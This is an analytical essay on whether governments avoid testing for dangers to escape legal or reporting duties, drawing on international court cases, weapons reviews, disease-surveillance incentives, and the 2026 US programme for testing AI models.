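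Suppose a government gives an AI model to a partner, which uses it to shut down another country's hospitals. Responsibility under Article 16 would seem to depend on what the government knew about the partner's plans. A test showing that the model can attack networks wouldn't prove that it knew the plans, and skipping the test wouldn't protect a government that had seen them. So, if this reading is right, Article 16 gives states little reason to avoid testing. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023) would also hold a state responsible if it should have known the circumstances, a form of constructive knowledge, but the principles are not binding law.

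In the Bosnian case, the International Court of Justice applied both actual and constructive knowledge to the same government, and the result shows how much can depend on the choice between them. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed the Muslim men of Srebrenica. Belgrade had given these forces substantial political, military and financial support. To find Serbia complicit in genocide, the judges needed proof that Belgrade was clearly aware that genocide was about to happen or under way. The complicity claim failed because the commanders had decided on the killings shortly before carrying them out, and nothing showed conclusively that they had told Belgrade.

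Serbia also had a duty to prevent genocide. That duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The judges found a breach because Serbia had influence over the killers and hadn't shown that it did anything to stop them. The first claim had failed for lack of proof that Serbia knew of the plan, but this one didn't require that proof.

The judges never had to decide what happens when a government chooses not to look for a risk, because they found that the government in Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the danger. A European Union negotiator had raised his concerns with President Milošević in person on 14 July, while the killings were going on.

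The judges also limited their ruling to the duty to prevent in the Genocide Convention, and did not decide whether states have a general duty to prevent others from breaking international law. They added that a state breaches the duty only if genocide actually takes place, so a government that ignores a serious risk can't be held responsible if no genocide follows. The ruling doesn't apply directly to AI. If a treaty on AI copied the requirement that the harm actually occur, most skipped tests would have no legal consequences, because most untested models wouldn't go on to cause a disaster.

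### When a state has a duty to find out

Environmental law comes closer to a duty to test. The International Court of Justice (2010) ruled on Argentina's complaint about a pulp mill that Uruguay had authorized on the river between them. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the judges said that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment if a planned industrial activity could do significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource. The state must complete the assessment before the project goes ahead, but its own law determines what the assessment must contain.

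In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had failed to cooperate properly with Argentina and the joint river commission during the planning, but had not breached its substantive duties to protect the environment, according to the Court's press release. McIntyre points out in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law* that the judgment links notifying other states to due diligence, the standard of care that states must meet. A state that assesses a project in secret may therefore still fall short of that standard.

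Testing helped Uruguay in court. Argentina claimed that the mill had pushed phenolic pollutants in the river above the legal limit. The International Court of Justice noted Uruguayan data showing that levels had exceeded the limit long before the mill opened, and found too little evidence to blame the mill.

Uruguay also had adverse findings in writing from its own environment agency, which reported in 2005 that the river already contained too much phosphorus and nitrogen, and that the mill would add about as much as the untreated sewage of a city of 65,000 people. The agency recommended accepting the increase only if it was compensated for. The judges quoted the report at length and still found no violation, partly because Uruguay was taking steps to compensate. They also noted that the mill accounted for a tiny share of the phosphorus, about 15 of roughly 19,000 tonnes a year.

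Without its own measurements, Uruguay would have had less evidence to answer Argentina, which was sampling the water from its side of the river. If a state's AI models are sold abroad, they can be tested there too. Declining to test them at home wouldn't keep the subject out of court, although the state's own results might not help it as much as Uruguay's did.

The duty to assess may well cover pollution from an AI data centre on a shared river. Extending it to a model's ability to attack networks would require an analogy, and nothing in the judgment suggests the judges had such risks in mind. If a court accepted the analogy, a government could still write undemanding rules for its own assessments and comply with them.

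If a state must assess only the risks it knows about, it also seems to benefit from not asking whether there are any. The Court partly closed this gap in 2015, in a case about a road that Costa Rica had built along its river border with Nicaragua. It held that a state must first find out whether an activity risks significant harm across the border. Unlike in the genocide case, the failure to do an assessment before building was a breach in itself, even though Nicaragua hadn't proved that the road did significant harm.

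The International Court of Justice gave the clearest statement of a duty to find out in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It said that due diligence requires states to "actively pursue the scientific information necessary" to assess how likely and how serious a harm is. States must also regulate private operators and monitor whether they comply. They must take more care when the possible harm is more probable and serious.

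The opinion makes allowances for states that lack the resources to obtain scientific information or act on it. This is reasonable for poor countries, but a government that has underfunded its testing institute might try the same excuse. The excuse would probably fail for a rich government, because the judges expect more care from states with developed economies and administrations.

New knowledge can also make the standard more demanding, so a government might worry that its own tests would add to its duties. But the judges put most weight on generally recognized evidence, which on climate change means the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. One government could not hold back such evidence for long by not running its own tests.

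Advisory opinions aren't binding, and this one concerns the environment. But the judges traced the duty to prevent environmental harm partly to the principle in *Corfu Channel*, which covers any violation of another state's rights. A lawyer could therefore argue that states must also investigate the risk that AI systems will do serious harm abroad. The argument would be strongest for catastrophic risks, because the law requires more care when the possible harm is more serious. This is a guess about how the law might develop. A government that disagreed might never have to defend its position in court, because it could decline to accept the Court's jurisdiction.

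### Weapons reviews

States already have a duty to examine new weapons, but no general duty to publish what they find. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This covers weapons that a state buys as well as those it makes. The review assesses whether using the weapon would be lawful, not whether it is safe in general, but the answer can depend on technical tests, such as how accurately the weapon hits its targets.

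Article 36 doesn't prescribe a procedure for reviewing weapons, and a party can keep its conclusions secret. Article 84 requires parties to send one another the laws and regulations they adopt to apply the Protocol. These may reveal that a state has a review procedure, but not what its reviews have found.

Article 36 requires a party that buys a drone able to select its own targets to review it, whether or not the drone uses AI. It doesn't cover a chatbot for the public, however dangerous. A general-purpose model that an army has adapted for cyberattacks is probably a means of warfare, but that is an interpretation of the text. The army would also have to decide whether each update made the model a new weapon that needs another review.

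More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but published counts of states known to review weapons systematically have generally been about twenty or fewer. These counts include the United States, which has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s but has never joined the Protocol.

Few parties are known to review their weapons, but this is weak evidence that governments prefer not to know. The parties have no general duty to report their findings, so fear of such a duty can't explain the low number. A government may also review its weapons without telling anyone, so the actual number that do is unknown. Many parties import their weapons and employ few military lawyers, and they may rely on the seller's review or never have considered the question.

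Some states may still avoid reviews because they fear the result. Even a secret finding that a weapon is unlawful would leave the army with equipment it had paid for and couldn't use, and anyone who used it anyway would be acting against written advice. But most of the states known to carry out reviews are wealthy and have sizeable armed forces or arms industries. These states also have the most to lose from finding that a new weapon is unlawful. This suggests that more states fail to review weapons because they lack staff and expertise than because they fear the result, unless wealthy states are just more open about their procedures.

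## Have states avoided looking for disease because they would have to report it?

International law requires many governments to review new weapons but lets them keep the results to themselves. By contrast, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) must report serious disease outbreaks within 24 hours of detecting them, according to Think Global Health's *Pandemic Prevention Begins at Home*. A government that never detects an outbreak therefore has nothing to report. WHO's rules also set standards for national surveillance. But *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, a 2006 draft by Malani and Ramanan Laxminarayan, reported that the rules at the time carried no penalty for failing to report.

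Reporting an outbreak can be very expensive. After Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours banned its food products, and it lost $790 million in food sales and tourism. That far exceeded what the epidemic cost Peru in health and productivity, according to a later draft of *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007). WHO discourages excessive restrictions, partly because they give governments a reason to hide outbreaks. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) reports that nearly a quarter of states still imposed trade and travel barriers against WHO's advice during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

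Governments also decide how many laboratories to fund and how many patients to test. This is much the same choice the ministry faces with its AI model, and governments have faced it for long enough to leave records.

In many of the known failures to report, governments concealed an outbreak or reported it late. Health officials in Guangdong told China's health ministry about a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases in November 2002, but China didn't report the outbreak, later named SARS, to WHO until February 2003. The National Research Council's *Sustaining Global Surveillance and Response to Emerging Zoonotic Diseases* (2009) describes a similar delay in Indonesia, where bird flu was known unofficially in August 2003 but the government didn't declare it until January 2004. Several Caribbean countries, worried about tourism, disguised dengue fever by calling it a "viral fever".

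These governments, or their officials, already had some information about disease. Strategic ignorance would come earlier, when a government decides how hard to look. The National Research Council thinks countries that are less eager to report outbreaks probably spend less on surveillance, but the reasoning for this comes mainly from models.

### Why restrictions affect the decision to look

*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) models a government that has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak. If the government reports this, it may get medical help, but other countries will probably restrict trade. If it says nothing, it may avoid the restrictions, but a widespread epidemic becomes more likely. Other countries know about these motives, so they also draw conclusions when the government reports nothing.

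The two earlier drafts add the decision about how much to spend on surveillance, which the government makes before it knows whether there will be an outbreak. If an outbreak occurs, surveillance may or may not detect it. If it does, the government chooses whether to report the outbreak, and WHO and the trading partners then respond. The outbreak either dies out or becomes an epidemic.

An example with invented numbers shows how the later steps affect the first. Suppose an undetected outbreak has a 50% chance of becoming an epidemic that costs the country 100. If the government detects the outbreak and fights it alone, the chance falls to 40%. If it also reports the outbreak and gets WHO's help, the chance falls to 10%, but the country bears the cost of the restrictions. Reporting lowers the expected cost of an epidemic from 40 to 10, so the government reports only if the restrictions cost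 less than 30.

An undetected outbreak costs 50 on average. The value of detecting it is the part of that cost which the government avoids.

| Cost of restrictions | Value of detection if the government may hide the outbreak | Value of detection if it must report the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 (it reports) | 20 |
| 35 | 10 (it hides the outbreak) | 5 |
| 45 | 10 (it hides the outbreak) | −5 |

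Write p for the probability of an outbreak, q(x) for the chance that surveillance costing x detects it, and V for the value of detection. The government increases its spending until

p × q′(x) × V = 1,

where q′(x) is the extra chance of detection that one more unit of spending buys. At that point, the last unit spent saves exactly one unit of expected harm. A lower V leads to less surveillance. If V is zero or negative, the government doesn't look at all.

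In the table, a government that intends to hide an outbreak still has some reason to look for it, because it can fight the disease alone. The 2007 draft assumes that the country has no medical resources of its own, so a government that wouldn't report an outbreak has no reason to look for one.

### How aid can reduce surveillance

WHO can help pay for surveillance, but in Malani's 2006 draft, aid without conditions mostly replaces the government's own spending. The aid doesn't change the value of detecting an outbreak, so the government wants the same total surveillance as before and cuts its own budget to match. Total surveillance rises only if the aid is larger than what the government would have spent without it.

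Aid can reduce surveillance if WHO insists on seeing everything the surveillance finds, for instance by having its own doctors do the tests. This condition works like an enforced duty to report. If restrictions cost 35, a government that would have hidden an outbreak now gains only 5 from detecting it, instead of 10, so it wants less surveillance. The exception is again aid larger than what the government would have spent.

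The 2006 draft doesn't reject this kind of aid. The outbreaks that surveillance does find become public and bring medical help, which may prevent more epidemics than the lost surveillance would have. The model alone can't show which effect is larger, because that depends on how strongly surveillance spending responds.

Medical help for reported outbreaks gives governments a better reason to look for disease. In the example, if WHO's help could stop every reported outbreak, the government would report as long as restrictions cost less than 40, and detection would be worth 10 more to it when it did. But the National Research Council notes that medical assistance is often worth several orders of magnitude less than the restrictions cost, in which case a modest increase in aid wouldn't change many decisions.

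The 2006 draft also considers punishing a country that suffers an epidemic without first reporting an outbreak. This would encourage surveillance, because the country would be punished whether it had hidden the outbreak or never detected it, much as a firm under strict liability must pay for harm regardless of what it knew. But WHO could confirm the failure to report only after the epidemic had begun, when the country had probably already lost much of its trade. A further penalty would then be hard to justify and might have little effect.

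### Restrictions on countries that report nothing

Trading partners sometimes act before a country has reported anything. Vietnam banned poultry imports from 16 countries in 2005 because of bird flu. Consumers can cause similar losses without any government order. French people ate 20 percent less poultry in 2006 before anyone had found the disease in France.

Malani and Laxminarayan's 2011 paper finds that restrictions encourage reporting when they are based on fear of an undetected outbreak. Suppose restrictions cost the government in the example 40 and the medical help it gets for reporting is worth 30. If partners leave silent countries alone, the government hides an outbreak, and detecting it is worth 10. If partners impose the same restrictions on silent countries half the time, a silent government loses 20 on average, and reporting adds only another 20. The medical help is worth more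 than that, so the government reports. Detecting an outbreak is now worth 20 instead of 10, which gives the government more reason to look for one.

This suspicion also hurts healthy countries, which have trouble proving that they are free of disease because a government can easily fake a clean result by testing only people it knows to be uninfected. The 2006 draft therefore suggests that WHO could audit countries that volunteer. Suppose three countries have outbreak risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and their partners know only the average, 0.3. The two safer countries accept an audit to show that they are below average, and partners can then infer that the third is riskier, as in unravelling. But this calculation assumes that surveillance always detects an outbreak, so it doesn't show whether audits would make countries look harder for disease.

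### Better tests and rumours

Better tests for a disease can make governments less willing to report it. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of an outbreak, and surveillance detects 90 percent of outbreaks but raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is no outbreak. After a positive result, the chance of an outbreak is 49 percent. If a new test cuts the false alarm rate to 1 percent, that chance rises to 83 percent. Trading partners then have more reason to impose restrictions after a report, and less reason to worry about a country that reports nothing.

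The better test also makes medical help more useful, since WHO is less likely to be responding to a false alarm. In the example, the expected value of help after a positive result rises from about 15 to 25. Suppose that, leaving this help aside, a government with the old test lost 10 more by reporting than by staying silent. It would have reported, because the help was worth more than the loss. If the better test raises the loss to 20, the government still reports, but if the loss rises to 30, it stops.

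In a 2007 draft, Malani and Laxminarayan find that better tests could increase or reduce both reporting and deaths. Under some technical assumptions, better tests lead governments to spend less on detecting outbreaks and more on ruling out false alarms. Double-checking a positive result can spare a government needless restrictions, while detecting another real outbreak may lead to restrictions.

Other countries also learn about outbreaks from rumours, press reports and leaks. The 2011 paper finds that this informal surveillance is less likely than better tests to discourage reporting. If a rumour has already made trading partners suspicious, they may impose restrictions even if the country says nothing, so the country loses less by confirming the outbreak. But in the 2007 draft, more accurate rumours can raise or lower how much governments spend on looking for disease, because they also lead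 to harsher restrictions on countries that confirm outbreaks.

### Meningitis reports from Africa

The incentives to report meningitis in Africa changed twice in a decade, so researchers could check whether reporting changed too. After an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated. The vaccine cost $55, too much for many travellers, and Saudi officials reportedly focused on people from countries where meningitis was common. Reporting cases could therefore make the pilgrimage harder for a country's citizens. In 1996, after another large outbreak, an international group began supplying subsidized vaccine to countries that could show their weekly cases had passed an epidemic threshold.

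Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, collected the meningitis reports that 54 African countries sent to WHO between 1966 and 2002. Their main analysis covers 1980 to 2002, the years for which they could compare meningitis with measles, which neither policy affected. They tracked from year to year whether each country reported any cases.

| Change in the yearly trend, in percentage points of countries reporting | After the Hajj requirement (1989–1995) | After the vaccine programme (1997–2002) |
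|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | −5.0 | +6.2 |
| Measles | −1.6 (not significant) | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Meningitis relative to measles | −3.4 | +6.6 |

Five percent of the countries is about 2.7, so the Hajj requirement was associated with nearly three more countries a year ceasing to report cases. The later rise in reporting was a little over three countries a year. The evidence for the fall is weaker than for the rise. Once measles is taken into account, the fall is significant only at the 10 percent level, and a simpler comparison of the periods before and after the Hajj requirement gives a similarly uncertain result.

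The total number of reported cases didn't fall significantly, which suggests that the countries that stopped reporting were mainly those with few cases. Reporting fell much more steeply outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a history of epidemics. Between 1966 and 1979, countries in the belt reported an average of 1,370 cases each, compared with 300 for the others. Laxminarayan and colleagues suggest that a country with small outbreaks could claim to have none and be believed, while one with a long record of epidemics couldn't.

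Perhaps the vaccine prevented outbreaks among returning pilgrims. If so, Laxminarayan and colleagues argue, reporting should also have dropped in the countries with the most cases, and the later vaccine programme should have reduced reports rather than increased them. The first argument isn't fully convincing, because their measure counts only whether a country reported any cases. A real decline could take a country from ten cases to none, but a country with thousands would still report some. The second argument is stronger, although a reward for reporting cases could also lead governments to exaggerate them.

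WHO also standardized how countries reported meningitis when the vaccine programme began. Laxminarayan and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole rise in reporting, because better procedures should have helped most inside the meningitis belt, but reporting rose more outside it. They also warn that a study like theirs can't prove what caused the changes.

The figures measure reporting, so they can't show whether governments looked less for disease. A country that reported no cases after 1988 may have hidden cases, stopped testing patients or had none. There is slightly better reason to think that governments looked more because of the vaccine programme, since they had to count cases every week to qualify. Laxminarayan and colleagues say the programme sped up improvements in surveillance, but they don't measure the amount of surveillance separately.

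### Slow reports

Governments that report an outbreak late may be unwilling to report it or unable to detect it. *Concealing Disease* compares these explanations using data on how promptly states reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014. If inability were the only cause, delays should depend on how well a country can detect and identify disease. If governments are also unwilling, then among countries with similar capacity, delays should be longer where reporting is likely to do more damage to trade and travel. *Concealing Disease* finds evidence that unwillingness contributes to delays, and concludes that better surveillance may not be enough to prevent them.

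The delay before a report can include both time before anyone detected the outbreak and time when officials knew about it but said nothing. A government that didn't want to report could lengthen either period. The finding therefore shows that motives affect reporting, but it doesn't show that governments looked less in order to avoid reporting.

Comparing official reports with unofficial ones helps a little to distinguish failing to look for disease from failing to report it. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* examines the time between an outbreak appearing on ProMED-mail, an informal disease-reporting network, and appearing in WHO reports. The gap was associated with civil liberties and human development. Somebody already knew about these outbreaks, so the study is mostly about how information was passed on rather than whether anyone looked for it. But a country's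 civil liberties may also affect how quickly doctors and journalists report an outbreak informally, and the researchers couldn't account for differences in communications technology.

In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, field epidemiologists named political and bureaucratic barriers, as well as too few staff, poor access to diagnostic tests and a lack of time. As with a testing institute left without computers, these shortages may suit a government that would rather not know about an outbreak, and the epidemiologists working under it might not be able to tell whether they do.

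### Mad cow disease

The spread of compulsory testing for mad cow disease in Europe comes closer to showing how many cases governments had been missing. The disease, bovine spongiform encephalopathy, destroys the brains of cattle, and people can catch a fatal form of it from infected beef. An animal usually carries the infection for several years before it looks ill. During the 1990s most European governments relied on farmers and vets to report cattle with symptoms, even though a farmer who reported a case could lose the herd.

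A country also had a lot to lose from its first case of mad cow disease. When the United States found one in 2003, its beef exports fell by 80 percent, although no people were infected, according to Malani and Laxminarayan's 2007 draft. The National Research Council nevertheless cites the United States' reporting of the case as an example of a country protecting its reputation for reliability.

Germany found a few infected cattle in the 1990s, all imported, and its government maintained that the German herd was free of the disease. Scientific advisers to the European Union concluded in mid-2000 that the herd was probably infected. That November, a voluntary test on a slaughtered cow found the first case in an animal born in Germany. Within weeks, Germany made testing compulsory for older cattle slaughtered for food, and the European Union did the same during 2001.

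Germany recorded 7 cases of BSE in 2000 and 125 in 2001, when it tested more than 2.5 million cattle, far more than in any earlier year. Because the disease takes years to develop, most of these animals must have been infected well before 2000. The increase therefore mainly reflects more testing, an effect that the meningitis and delay studies can't show.

It doesn't show that fear had kept Germany from looking. Quick tests suitable for slaughterhouses had only recently become available. The disease was also rare, with fewer than one positive result for every 20,000 tests in 2001. At that rate, a random sample of 5,000 cattle would have had more than a three in four chance of containing no cases, so a government could have tested in good faith and found nothing. But German officials had reasons to be content with a system that found no native cases, and the advisers' warning hadn't led them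 to test all slaughtered cattle.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Looking for disease is comparable to testing AI in the duty to report, the threat of restrictions and the difficulty of proving a clean result. The biggest difference is that outbreaks tend to become known even if the state doesn't look for them, because people fall ill, doctors talk and travellers carry the infection abroad. Malani's 2006 draft assumes that even an authoritarian government can't hide a full epidemic, so a government that doesn't look only delays the bad news and may make it worse. An AI fault can go unnoticed until someone exploits it, and perhaps even afterwards.

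This makes ignorance more attractive. In the outbreak example, a government that missed the disease had an even chance of an epidemic costing 100. Suppose an undetected AI fault has only a 0.1 chance of leading to a disaster costing the same, and that repairing the fault removes the danger. If the government must report the fault and would then face restrictions costing 20, it loses more by finding the fault than the 10 it could expect to lose by not knowing. With the same restrictions, the government in the outbreak example gained 20 by detecting the disease.

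Mad cow disease is a closer parallel to AI than SARS or cholera because infected cattle looked healthy for years. It also shows that governments can find a hidden danger when they are required to look for it. But the German government knew which animals to test and had a laboratory test that could identify the disease in brain tissue, while nobody has an equally established test for every dangerous ability of an AI model.

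Governments may have a stronger reason to test AI systems than to look for disease, because the problems they find may be easier to fix. A country with an outbreak may need vaccine or doctors from abroad, and it usually has to report the outbreak to get them. An AI developer can often reduce a system's risks without foreign help, and a government that finds a fault before release can delay the system, which it can't do with an outbreak. *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* (Resources, 2009), which describes a separate model of disease surveillance, says that countries are more likely to look for diseases they can control. By analogy, governments are probably most willing to test for AI faults that developers know how to fix. They would have less reason to look for a dangerous ability that nobody could remove without making the system much less useful.

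## Are governments declining to test AI systems for fear of the results?

The evidence from AI itself is recent and comes mostly from the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. In June 2026 the US government set up a testing programme. Over the next five months it reportedly exempted a whole class of models, stopped publishing test results, refused to release the programme's rules and asked developers to withhold new models from an ally's testers. Fear of bad results could explain any of these decisions, but so could more ordinary motives.

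### Who tests what

The new US programme comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June. The order tells several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are in cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough for the programme to cover. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

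Developers don't have to take part, since the order creates no licence or permit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the programme may miss risks if major developers stay out, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets. However, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that industry executives consider it risky to skip the review, particularly if someone raises safety concerns afterwards.

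An older testing institute in the Commerce Department runs its own evaluations. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May 2026 its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, adds that developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. All five major US developers now give the institute early access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But nobody in the government or the companies is legally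 required to heed it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent, but it has far more money than its US counterpart. The Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026) puts the US institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer puts the US figure at $15 million this year because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. By its count, the British institute has almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff.

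| | US classified programme | US institute | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Closed US models with the strongest hacking abilities, according to press reports | US models before and after release, and some Chinese models | Leading developers' models, often before release |
| Power to demand access | None | None | None |
| Budget | No new money in the order | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Roughly $80–90 million a year |
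| What becomes public | Neither the rules nor the results | General guidance, but no model assessments since June 2026 | Some findings, including in developers' own reports |

China has no equivalent body. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin write in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that China's internet regulator has called for safety testing, but that several ministries and agencies share oversight of AI. Some of these agencies lack technical expertise, while many of the country's best experts work in private research institutes that can't demand access to companies' most advanced models. The government has sent officials to AI companies to discuss limiting the release of such models.

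This looks like an inability to test, though the Chinese government has broad authority over technology companies and could presumably build a testing institute if it made one a priority. Lee and Hedlin don't suggest that it prefers not to know what tests would show, and they give no evidence about its motives.

### The exemption for open-weight models

The clearest reported refusal to test concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. On 4 August 2026, US officials discussed the new programme with staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, and reportedly told them the government wouldn't test such models. *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, attributes this to two unnamed sources. Ramkumar's Wall Street Journal report also relied on unnamed sources. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett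 (2026) reported the exemption for Politico in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

Several news organizations heard much the same thing, though they may have spoken to some of the same people. Outsiders cannot check their accounts against the rules, which the White House has no plans to publish, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026).

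The accounts differ in which models they list as exempt. Ramkumar says that the exemption covers open models made by US companies, and that the programme applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report, says that Chinese open models are exempt too. This is compatible with Ramkumar's account, because a programme limited to closed American models would leave out Chinese open ones anyway. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* ("White House AI review excludes US open-weight models", 2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that some exempt models might face review later if their abilities increase sharply.

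Press coverage up to early November doesn't seem to mention any change to the exemption. But the rules are unpublished, so officials could have revised them without outsiders noticing.

None of these reports quotes an official explaining the exemption. At a conference that week, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He also said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and quickly become obsolete.

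These remarks suggest that the motive was industrial policy, which would explain the exemption well. Chinese companies were releasing cheap open models that rivalled the best American ones, and American technology executives were objecting to possible restrictions on open models. A review of up to 30 days could have delayed American open models but not Chinese ones.

Cost is a weaker explanation. The testers are short of money, but the US institute had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* places the model about eight months behind the frontier. A belief that open models are too weak to be worth testing wouldn't explain the exemption, because the programme already leaves out models below its capability threshold. The exemption matters only for highly capable open models, which a cautious government would especially want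 to test because developers can't recall them after release.

Officials may also have doubted that the tests would be useful. Users can retrain an open model, so a test before release might not show what later versions could do. This is a reasonable concern, but none of the reports attributes it to an official, and testers can partly allow for it by removing a model's safeguards. A wish to keep the model's abilities secret is an even weaker explanation, because any foreign intelligence service can download an open model and measure its abilities.

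Officials may have feared the results of testing American open models, though there are reasons to doubt it. If a test had found that a model was good at attacking networks, they would have had to choose between holding back an industry they wanted to promote and allowing the release with a warning on file. The ministry in the worked example avoids testing for much the same reason. But the US government accepts this risk when it tests closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where it seems to have at least as much to lose. Not testing also protects officials less with open models, because independent researchers can find the faults after release.

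A government may fear a result because it would hurt an industry, so fear of the results is hard to separate from industrial policy. Secret testing helps to distinguish them, because it removes the risk of exposure but still causes delay. The US programme is classified, so officials already had something close to a secret test, and they still exempted open models. This suggests that they wanted to avoid delay, provided that they trusted the secrecy. They had reason to doubt it, since five people told Reuters about that meeting.

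### Unpublished results and secret rules

*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says that Cairncross and other officials told the US institute to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the June order. The institute continued to evaluate models internally. If any of the unpublished results are adverse, withholding them is concealment rather than strategic ignorance.

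The newspaper's unnamed sources describe a struggle over who would control testing. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more influence. Others were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing. Wanting control of testing would be a sufficient motive for the halt even if every test result had been reassuring.

However, the reason given for the halt should have stopped applying on 3 August, when the White House said the testing framework was final (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In November the institute still wasn't publishing its assessments, and it had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been instructed to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White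 House might alter or mute the institute's findings to suit the technology industry. The institute still issues general advice, including a NIST guide on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

The government may have completed tests without publishing the results in an earlier case. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) describes a two-day exercise in October 2024 in which researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. The systems included Meta's open-weight model Llama. NIST finished a report near the end of the Biden administration, but it remained unpublished after Trump took office, reportedly because it might conflict with the new administration's policies. If so, officials were worried about the report's political implications, and the tests had already produced their findings.

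The framework has also stayed secret. A White House spokesperson said that the fact that some of the material is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. Allen (2026) sets out the group's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. He says that the government is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers can use them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

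The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused to release anything on 30 October, despite its September agreement with the group. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, summarizes the official list of withheld records.

| Withheld records | Pages | Main grounds |
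|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, and privileged advice |
| A May draft of an order on AI security | 7 | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same information-sharing law, and commercial confidentiality |

None of these records appears to be a test result, so the refusal doesn't show that the government has adverse results, let alone that it avoided getting any.

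The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published threshold could show rivals which abilities worry the NSA and might help a developer train a model that scores just below it. The messages to companies could reveal which organizations get powerful hacking tools early. It is less clear why the government can't release even part of a seven-page document about a voluntary scheme, especially after the spokesperson's remark about unclassified material.

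Secrecy could also hide weak tests. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert checks the result, and proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standard. Without such a check, a government that preferred not to find faults could choose an easy test and let the public assume it was strict. There is no evidence that the US government has done this, but the public cannot rule it out.

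In the models, a government that can keep its results private has more reason to test. The secrecy that frustrates Protect Democracy may therefore help make officials willing to test. If courts forced the government to release records like these, officials might expect requests for test results next.

### Keeping new models from British testers

In September 2026 the British institute lost early access to some American models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out. Later that month Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until US authorities had tested them (relayed in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

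A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the official also said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which fits such a policy only if the American tests came first.

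The official's reason is plausible, because a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software helps whoever gets it first to repair or exploit them. Earlier that month, British officials had suggested another motive to the Financial Times, saying they saw Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 as part of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

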